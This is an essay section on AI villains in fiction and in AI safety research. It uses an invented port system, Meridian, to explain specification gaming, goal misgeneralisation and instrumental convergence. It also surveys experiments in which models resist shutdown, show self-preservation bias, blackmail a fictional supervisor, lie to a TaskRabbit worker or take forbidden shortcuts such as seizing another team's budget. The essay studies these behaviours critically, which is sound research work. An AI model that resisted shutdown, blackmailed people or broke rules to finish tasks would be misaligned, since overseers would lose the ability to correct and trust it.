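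The models had particular trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often made them crudely aggressive instead. Yi and colleagues blame safety training. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of that training. If models have the same trouble with machine villains, a model writing Meridian might make it rage on every screen when it should be quietly deceiving the port's managers. The experiment can't show how often models would choose to write a villain, because the prompts assigned the role.

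Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared characters in generated and human-written stories. CASPER is a program that uses a language model to classify a story's protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, which come from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman:

| Pair | What it asks about the character |
|---|---|
| Stylization or naturalism | An exaggerated type, or a lifelike person? |
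| Coherence or incoherence | Do actions, speech and inner life fit together? |
| Wholeness or fragmentariness | A full personality, or only parts of one? |
| Literalness or symbolism | Just an individual, or also a symbol of an idea? |
| Complexity or simplicity | Several conflicting traits, or one or two dominant ones? |
| Transparency or opacity | Can the reader see the character's thoughts and motives? |
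| Dynamism or staticism | Does the character change? |
| Closure or openness | Does the story settle the character's fate? |

The human-written stories were 200 recent ones from Reddit, 50 each in domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. A model wrote a prompt to match each story. Eight models, most of them small and all now old, then wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. They were GPT-4o mini, three versions of Llama, two of Phi-3 and two of Mistral.

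The clearest difference was that most of the human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved at the end, while most of the generated ones did not. The models' protagonists were also more likely to be stylized, change during the story and stand for an idea. In both sets, the large majority of protagonists were coherent, whole and transparent. Of the four genres, science fiction and fantasy had the most stylized and symbolic generated protagonists.

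The result for stylization is uncertain, because the paper's summary of the average character lists the human protagonist as stylized and the generated one as natural, which contradicts its more detailed comparison. The classifier also makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and would be 100% for a perfect classifier, ranged from 57% for wholeness to 84% for dynamism. In one set of stories, it found closure in 25%, while trained annotators found it in 41%. Comparing human and generated stories is safer than relying on the percentage for either group alone, provided the classifier makes similar errors on both.

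CASPER does not cover AI characters as a group, because Brei and colleagues classified only protagonists and did not record which of them were machines. A machine villain would usually go uncounted. Even if one were counted, the eight pairs would not show whether its motive was human. Meridian would be equally simple, coherent and transparent whether it announced that it hated its owners or that it had to keep the harbour clear. A researcher interested in machine villains would have to add a question about why the machine does harm.

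### Harm without malice

In **specification gaming**, a system meets its objective as written but not the purpose behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to an unforeseen flaw in the objective. Suppose Meridian's designers want it to unload ships quickly, so they give it a point for every hour no ship is waiting in the harbour. Turning ships away earns more points than unloading them faster, so Meridian learns to do that, and its score keeps rising while the shops run out of food.

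In **goal misgeneralisation**, the objective is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to match it in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video game in which an AI player earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the end of the level nearly always means getting the coin, so the player learns to head for the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the player runs past it.

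Meridian could make the same mistake even with a good objective. Suppose it earns points only for cargo that reaches its buyers, and in training all such cargo left by the east gate. It may learn to send containers through the east gate, and keep doing so after a flood has washed away the road outside.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes incompetence in a new situation from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because the usual remedy for incompetence can make a system with the wrong goal do more harm. If Meridian were bad at planning for floods, better planning would help it find another road, but if its goal is to use the east gate, better planning will put more containers in the water.

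One way to tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation is to ask whether the bad behaviour would earn a high score. Turning ships away earns a high score, so the designers need to change the scoring. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the scoring was right and the player needed to train on levels with the coin in other places. A system can have both problems.

**Instrumental convergence** is the general idea behind Carlsmith's claim that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival and resources are the standard examples. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Bostrom's version closely.

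Suppose Meridian has an 80% chance of completing a delivery if it stays on, but there is a 25% chance that a technician will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 80% if it disables the switch and 60% (0.75 × 0.80) if it doesn't. The calculation would be the same if its task were to prove theorems or sort photographs, so systems with very different goals could have a reason to disable the switch.

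Each cause gives the villain a different plot and calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What Meridian does | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Attacks its owners and tells them why | Treating it better |
| Specification gaming | Turns ships away to keep the harbour empty | A score based on delivered cargo |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Sends containers into a flood | Training with other gates and blocked roads |
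| Instrumental convergence | Disables its off switch to finish a delivery | Giving enough weight to obeying a shutdown |

Without resentment, Meridian has no reason to single out its owners or to stop once they have suffered enough, and an apology would not change anything. The early chapters would be less exciting, because a harbour with no queue looks like a success to anyone who watches only the score. Fiction can still use such plots, and in the analysis by Sermanet and colleagues, misinterpreted instructions were the most common cause of fictional machines' bad decisions.

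### Would a machine try to survive?

A villain that fights to stay switched on is the hardest kind to classify because it needs no grievance. It could be a frightened character, or a system that calculates that it can't finish its work if someone turns it off. The journalist Amanda Gefter asked three researchers about this question for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

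The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told her that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. It would therefore adopt survival as a goal even if nobody had given it that goal.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks this argument misunderstands intelligence. A person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first gather the world's resources and make sure that nobody can interfere. She suggests that people who imagine such an AI are picturing a big corporation, which puts profit above everything else, a comparison she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. She also thinks that fluent language makes an AI seem to have a will to live, whereas nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, is scheming to avoid being shut off.

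Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, thinks a machine could care about its survival, but only if its parts depended on one another and on the outside world, and could fail. He argues that a living cell must keep rebuilding itself with materials from its surroundings, so what happens to it can be good or bad for it, whereas a chatbot does not fall apart if it writes the wrong words. He imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but overheats if it works too hard. If someone asked it to do a job, it might suggest waiting until the next day. On this view, survival would be the robot's most basic concern, not a step towards a goal that someone else had given it.

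Di Paolo's argument is a good reason to doubt Hinton's remark in a 2025 lecture that chatbots "want to survive like we do." But a system could act to keep itself running without caring whether it does. A chess program protects its queen because the queen helps it win, and it feels no loss when its opponent captures the queen. A system that plans could likewise protect its own operation because running helps it reach its goals.

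Mitchell's coffee example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to extreme subgoals. But people want many things besides coffee, including the goodwill of others, and Carlsmith's point about effort also applies, since taking over the world is far more work than getting a coffee justifies. The example is therefore weak evidence about a system that values almost nothing except its task and can disable its off switch with one command. Sora is also a poor test, because making a video on request doesn't involve choosing a long series of actions in the world.

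The comparison with corporations may explain why people find this kind of AI easy to imagine, but it can't show that they are wrong. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), a reply to an earlier article in which Chiang made the same comparison. Alexander wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as evidence that fusion power is impossible. Some of his readers complained, correctly, that the post does not show that the fear of AI is justified. Showing that would require an argument about how AI systems work.

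Hinton's argument is about how AI systems work, but it moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad points out that an agent can have other goals, such as respect for people's preferences, that may conflict with staying on. In the delivery example, suppose that success is worth 1 to Meridian and that tampering with the switch carries a penalty of *c*. Tampering is then worth 0.80 − *c* and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.60, so Meridian will tamper only if *c* is less than 0.20. If *c* is greater than 0.20, Meridian will let the technician turn it off, even if it realises that staying on would help it succeed.

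The same penalty, *c*, matters in a more formal argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad also discusses. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its off button will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Any *c* above zero breaks that assumption. Thorstad compares this with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

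Thorstad also points out that, to predict an existential catastrophe, the argument would have to show that systems will resist shutdown even when staying on leads to one. Such a catastrophe would ruin many goals, including that of a delivery system that cares about satisfying customers, since it would have no customers left. His objections show that the argument needs further premises, but those premises could still be true. Developers might fail to give a system the right mix of goals, and Thorstad himself argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

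### Tests that supply the motive

Experiments could show how current models weigh a task against an order to stop, but the researchers' instructions often supply much of the motive. In a popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay adds that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, had given it an account and a false name, and had reminded it partway through that the worker could solve the puzzle. The model did make up the vision impairment itself.

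In his lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it. Gefter found a test of this kind by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, but Hinton told her that he had relied on a document from Anthropic. Apollo's researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email saying that it would be shut down because the company had dropped that aim, along with information on how it could copy itself.

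Hinton's argument is about goals that humans give, so replying that humans gave the model its goal is not enough. The more serious problem is the phrase "nothing else matters", which is in effect an instruction to treat *c* as zero. The test can show that a model can protect itself for the sake of a goal, but not how often it would do so under ordinary instructions. Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which a model threatens a fictional supervisor who plans to shut it down, also give the model a strong motive.

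In a plainer test, which Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

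Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further, and resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. Telling the models how to shut themselves down was enough, and so was telling them the reason, that someone would wipe them and install a more capable system. That reason would not reassure a character who feared death, so the resistance looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions.

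Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency rather than resistance. They asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test results. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the old system and once as the proposed replacement. They counted it as self-preservation if a model voted to keep the old system in the first role but to install the new one in the second.

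Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. A model playing the old system might cite switching costs that were not in the scenario, then dismiss the same costs when playing the replacement.

The results show that a model's role can bias its advice, which matters if companies let models help decide on their own replacement. They are weak evidence of a will to survive, because the prompt assigned both roles and a good lawyer could also argue for either side. More reasoning generally reduced the bias. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the rate fell from 85.6% with reasoning off to 41.6% with it on. That doesn't fit the idea that a model will reason its way to self-preservation, although these scenarios asked for a single recommendation, not a long plan that survival would help.

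In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid giving the models a motive. They tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks in a simulated computer system. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut down the model's machine. Most versions of the tasks prohibited the shortcut, and the prompt never suggested it.

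The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Higher stakes made no difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

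When a task permitted the shortcut, models took it less often if it was useless, as one would expect if they took it because it helped. This supports a modest version of Hinton's argument. Models sometimes break rules to finish a task, and keeping a machine running can be one way to do so. But not all the shortcuts involved survival, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning coherently against their users.

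The tasks were also short, and a model might have suspected a test without mentioning it. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced that to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked.

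## The lone hero and harms that no hero can stop

Shutdown experiments test whether one system will let someone turn it off. A lone-hero rescue also needs one machine to stop and one person who can reach the switch, but some accounts of AI risk include neither.

### What a rescue needs

A rescue plot needs one culprit, one point of failure, one person who understands the danger and one decisive act. The Meridian story has all four. Meridian causes all the harm, its main processor controls every robot, Dana Holt knows what is wrong, and tearing out the processor ends the attack. If the company had kept a second copy of Meridian in another city, her climb into the core would have achieved much less.

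The plot also depends on the assumption that the world will work again once the machine is gone, with people able to unload the ships the next morning. If the ports had dismissed their last crane drivers ten years earlier, Holt would have stopped the killing but caused a food shortage.

A takeover by a single system, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn, at least has one culprit. Structural risk usually has none of the four.

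### How generated stories end

The best evidence on how models resolve a plot comes from *StoryScope*, a study of general fiction. It started with 10,272 published short stories and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a prompt for each one that kept its main characters, setting and themes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the prompts. Including the human originals, the study had 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

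The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to compare 600 of the stories and propose questions that might distinguish one writer from another. After they merged near-duplicates, 304 questions remained, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Two people also answered 20 questions about each of 12 stories. They agreed with the model more closely (an average kappa of 0.84) than with each other (0.74), but the check was too small to show how reliable any single question is.

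These differences matter most for a rescue plot:

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator comments on the story's themes | 52% | 77% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

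Stories written by AI typically follow one line of events to an ending that the main character chooses, and the narrator explains what it meant. This structure would suit a lone hero well, but the stories are not specifically about the future of AI.

The fourth row also limits what anyone can conclude about rescues. A rescue ends a danger through an outward act, so stories that end in inner acceptance don't qualify. At most 53% of the AI stories can therefore be rescues. For the human stories, the maximum is 46%, the share in which the protagonist's choices settle the matter. The actual shares are probably far lower, and the 23-point gap in the first row does not show that models write more rescues than people do. The endings in inner acceptance fit the calm, reconciling plots that Rettberg and Wigers found.

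The method may explain part of the gap in subplots. A one-paragraph prompt can easily leave out a subplot, which the model would then have to invent. Three of the models also wrote about 3,000 words per story, half the human average, which leaves less room for subplots. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers selected these features for differences that held across all five models, including Claude and GPT, which wrote slightly more than the human authors.

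### Harm from the structure of a situation

Correcting one person or system would do little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this pushed governments that were mostly trying to defend themselves into a much larger war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

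AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better data analysis might let a country track submarines that used to be safe. A rival that feared losing its submarines would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons, and a hero would have no malfunctioning program to stop, because the submarine tracker would have worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

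The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slower process, which he calls "going out with a whimper". Some goals are easier to measure than others. A school, for example, can measure test scores more easily than understanding. According to the summary in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, machine learning widens this gap because it is especially good at pursuing measurable goals. As AI improves, institutions optimize for those measures well past the point where they reflect what people want.

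This resembles the version of Meridian that turned ships away to keep the harbour empty. The designers of one port could notice that the shops were short of goods and change how Meridian was scored. In Christiano's account, the same problem occurs in many institutions at once, and people may have no better measure to switch to.

He also doubts that anyone would be in a position to act like Dana Holt. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely world is one in which very few people understand the most important fields. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because they would have no alternative to the automated systems and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. He said that almost everyone "doing anything in the world", most of them machines by then, would oppose going back.

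### Companies that trade with each other

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote several stories about human extinction for *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). No single person or machine causes the extinction in any of them. The best known is about a **production web**, a group of automated companies that supply one another with materials, machines and power until they no longer need anything from outside the group.

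*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, in which two competitive pressures create the web. Companies automate their work to operate faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Once the companies can buy from and sell to each other, they don't depend on people for production or sales, so they have no business reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually become harmful.

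"Agent-agnostic" in Critch's title means that the process doesn't depend much on which agent carries out which part. If a hero shut down the web's steel supplier, the other companies would still need steel, and whoever sold it to them fastest would take its place. To stop the process, the hero would have to remove the demand for fast deals, which isn't confined to any one company.

### Decisions that seem reasonable at each step

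Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy's output, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions could lose their current reasons to look after people.

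No one has to plan this. It could happen through a series of choices that make sense to whoever makes them:

1. A company lets AI make some decisions because it is cheaper and faster. Competitors that insist on close human supervision lose business, so they follow.
2. Companies expect to automate more jobs and stop training people for them. Students avoid those careers. Skilled people become scarce, which makes automation look even better.
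3. Less income goes to workers. They have less to spend, so what they want has less influence on what companies make.
4. Governments also automate, partly because a rival country might gain an advantage if they didn't. More of their revenue comes from AI companies, and they depend less on citizens.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

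Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, that illustrates the fourth step. He thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the machines' speed. An adversary could say the same about the United States, and each would then be waiting for a sign that the other had started.

The early steps could be pleasant. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live well but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use.

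Fixing a problem in one part of society can weaken another part. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can ignore their people more easily because they don't need to tax them. Automating the police and army would remove another check on the government, since human officers and soldiers can refuse orders.

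### Objections to the structural accounts

One objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for imagining societies that slide towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He argues that both include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide. He shares the historian Alex Roland's view that people decide whether to go through the doors that technology may open.

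Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the AI exists. He calls such an upheaval a **social singularity**.

His criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and act together. They answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken the political response, and that automated states could prevent protests. This mainly explains how resistance could fail, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to cases where it succeeded, such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that the steps would follow one another smoothly, but it doesn't make the future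 safer, since a violent conflict over AI could also do great harm.

A second objection is that people would still own the companies. If every company in a production web has AI that does exactly what its shareholders want, the profits belong to people who can spend them on food and hospitals, and it isn't obvious why they would let the companies harm them. The production web therefore needs a further premise about how owners lose control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's suggestion that owning wealth is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they did not starve, so the example supports a relative loss of power better than it supports extinction. Ownership would also give less protection to people with few or no shares.

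It is also hard to say how likely any of this is. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to the claim that Christiano's slow failure is probable enough to worry about, but does not call any of them decisive. Critch is far more worried, and in 2024 he estimated a chance of about 50%, in addition to other risks, that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is a personal judgement, and the accounts contain no measurements that would confirm or refute it.

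Calling a harm "structural" may also excuse people who deserve blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarks that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. Competition can explain why a company took a risk without making the decision acceptable. A good structural account should identify who made that decision.

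### One premise, told twice

Kulveit and colleagues list the choice of suppliers among the decisions that companies may hand to AI. The two versions below, both made up for illustration, start from that premise. The first is a rescue plot:

> By 2034 every supermarket chain in the country buys its food through an AI agent called Harvest. Joan Pike, who used to work on Harvest, discovers that it is cancelling grain shipments to force the government to drop a law against it. Her old manager laughs at her. With the shelves empty and crowds in the streets, she breaks into the data centre and deletes Harvest with a command that only she remembers, and by evening the lorries are moving again.

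The second is a structural account:

> In 2029 one of the country's ten supermarket chains lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. The agent gets good prices, and most of the other chains buy similar agents. One keeps its human buyers for two years, then buys an agent after losing customers to cheaper shops. The agents favour suppliers whose software answers in seconds, so small mills that negotiate by telephone lose their orders and close. The chains let their buyers go, and food is cheap for five years. Then the harvest fails. All ten agents choose the same large supplier as the safest, and it cannot fill the orders. One manager switches her agent off, but she has no buyers left and few mills to call, and her shelves end up emptier than any other chain's.

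The agents in the second version may seem to confirm each other's choice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake, which can look just like agreement. A manager who saw ten confident recommendations for one supplier might feel reassured, even though the recommendations weren't independent.

Some invented figures show why each chain's choice is reasonable. Suppose an agent saves a chain £5 million a year, but makes the food supply more fragile. The extra shortages cost every chain, including the one with the agent, an average of £1 million a year. The table shows each chain's yearly gain or loss in millions of pounds:

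| Chains using agents | Each chain with an agent | Each chain with human buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +4 | −1 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 |
| 10 | −5 | – |

A chain is £4 million better off with an agent, whatever the others do. But when all ten chains use agents, each loses £5 million. If one manager then bravely goes back to human buyers, the cost of shortages to every chain falls only from £10 million to £9 million. Her own chain's loss grows from £5 million to £9 million, and she might lose her job.

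A rule for all the chains would work better. If each chain had to pay more than £4 million a year to use an agent, none would gain by using one, and all ten would avoid the loss. Such a rule is hard to arrange, because somebody has to estimate the cost of shortages before they happen, and the rule may not cover a chain based abroad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no authority stands above countries in the way that a government stands above companies.

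The conclusion also depends on the size of the hidden cost. If each agent added only £0.3 million to every chain's costs, ten agents would cost each chain £3 million and save it £5 million, so every chain would gain. The same steps can lead to disaster or to cheaper food, so a structural account is only as reliable as its evidence about that cost. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much AI spends without supervision. They also suggest mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

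The rescue plot leaves out much of what a reader would need to prevent the shortage:

- the savings that persuaded each chain to buy an agent
- the chain that held out and lost customers
- the five good years, when a warning would have sounded foolish
- the mills and buyers that no longer exist when people need them
- the similarity of the agents, which turns one mistake into ten
- any rule that could have applied to all the chains before the harvest failed

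The first version gives Harvest a motive, which is to defeat a law. A reader of that version might reasonably conclude that supermarkets should check their software for hidden plans, but in the second version the check would find nothing.

### Stories without a rescuer

Human writers have often told stories without a rescuer. In *StoryScope*, the protagonist's choices settled only part of the plot, or none of it, in 54% of the published human stories. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a vast machine for everything. When it begins to fail, they get used to each new fault, and by the time it stops nobody knows how to repair it. One man sees what is coming but is unable to save anyone.

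Christiano and Critch also wrote stories with no hero. Both wrote for readers who already cared about the subject, so their example doesn't show that such plots can hold a general audience. Forster's story centres on a mother and son, which gives the reader someone to follow even though neither can fix the machine.

Political writing about AI also differs on who should act. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. In the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, progress comes from entrepreneurs who build things, and it is the only one of the three with much of a role for heroic individuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, wants countries to act together and be able to halt AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts its hopes in communities that can refuse harmful technology.

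A structural story needn't be hopeless, and individuals can matter in it. The supermarket plot could follow a miller losing her orders, a buyer who keeps a list of the old suppliers, and an official who spends four years persuading the chains to accept a common rule. None of them would save the country alone. Keeping three plots going at once may be harder for a language model, since few of the AI stories in *StoryScope* had even one subplot.

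## What happens when models are trained on AI stories

Stories about AI can end up in the training text of later models, whether people or models wrote them. Some researchers suspect that this helps the stories come true. A model that has learned from many tales of treacherous machines might come to predict treachery whenever the speaker is an AI, and then behave that way when a developer gives it the role of an AI assistant. The safety researcher Alex Turner described the idea in 2025 as **self-fulfilling misalignment**. The full loop would have four steps:

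1. People write about dangerous AI in novels, film summaries, news articles and research papers.
2. Developers train a model on that text, and it learns what to expect from anything called an AI.
3. In the role of an AI assistant, the model acts on those expectations, or it writes more stories of the same kind.
4. Reports of its behaviour and copies of its stories enter the training text of the next model.

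Acting like a fictional machine and writing about one are separate effects, and nearly all the experiments so far have measured behaviour.

Fiction is also only part of the text about AI that models are trained on. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the examples of chatbots in training text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while discussion of future superintelligent AI focuses on misalignment. If progress is gradual, each new model will resemble the last, so the chatbot examples should matter more. A model that treated itself as a superintelligence would have much worse examples to follow.

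### Adding good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

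Other language models wrote the extra documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plots. One good example outlines a film in which an AI that checks another AI's code chooses to be honest. One bad example is a news feature about an AI that notices a security flaw and keeps quiet.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

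| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures in the last column come from models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the textbook questions. The effect persisted after post-training, although the gap between the first and last rows narrowed from 36 points to 25. Bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Random answers would give 50%, so the 45% in the first row is closer to no strong preference than to a villain's character.

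The third row doesn't fit the loop well, because after post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one that wasn't. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But timing seems to matter. When they added the bad examples only in the last tenth of the training before post-training, the rate rose to 67%, and it was still 42% after post-training.

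The experiment tested text about AI in general, not fiction specifically. The blocklist removed research papers along with novels, and science fiction was only one of several forms among the added documents. The team also trained each model only once, and multiple-choice questions can't measure what a model would do over a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy learned from 230,000 of the good examples, another from 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third from neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. This training included nothing about safety, so it could not hide the effect of the documents.

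On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their results were closer together. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the averages did not differ significantly. In a blackmail test, however, the copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment a more prominent topic, however the AI in them behaves. If so, the model isn't simply copying the characters it has learned about.

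### The blackmail test

Anthropic made this kind of test famous in 2025. In one version, a model has the goal of serving American interests and reads and answers a company's emails. The emails show that the company's leaders have approved wiping the model and that Kyle, the man in charge of doing it, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later attempts to fix the problem.

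Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the model had drawn the wrong lesson from training on other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, which gave little guidance to a model that could act by itself with tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI would behave in one.

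They add that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica put this claim in the headline of *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), which also quotes Anthropic's broader wording, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

As one remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, and used 1/28 as much text.

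The researchers also tried a remedy closer to the proposed cause. They had a model write stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail. Training on a small set of them (14 million tokens) significantly lowered the rate of misbehaviour. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

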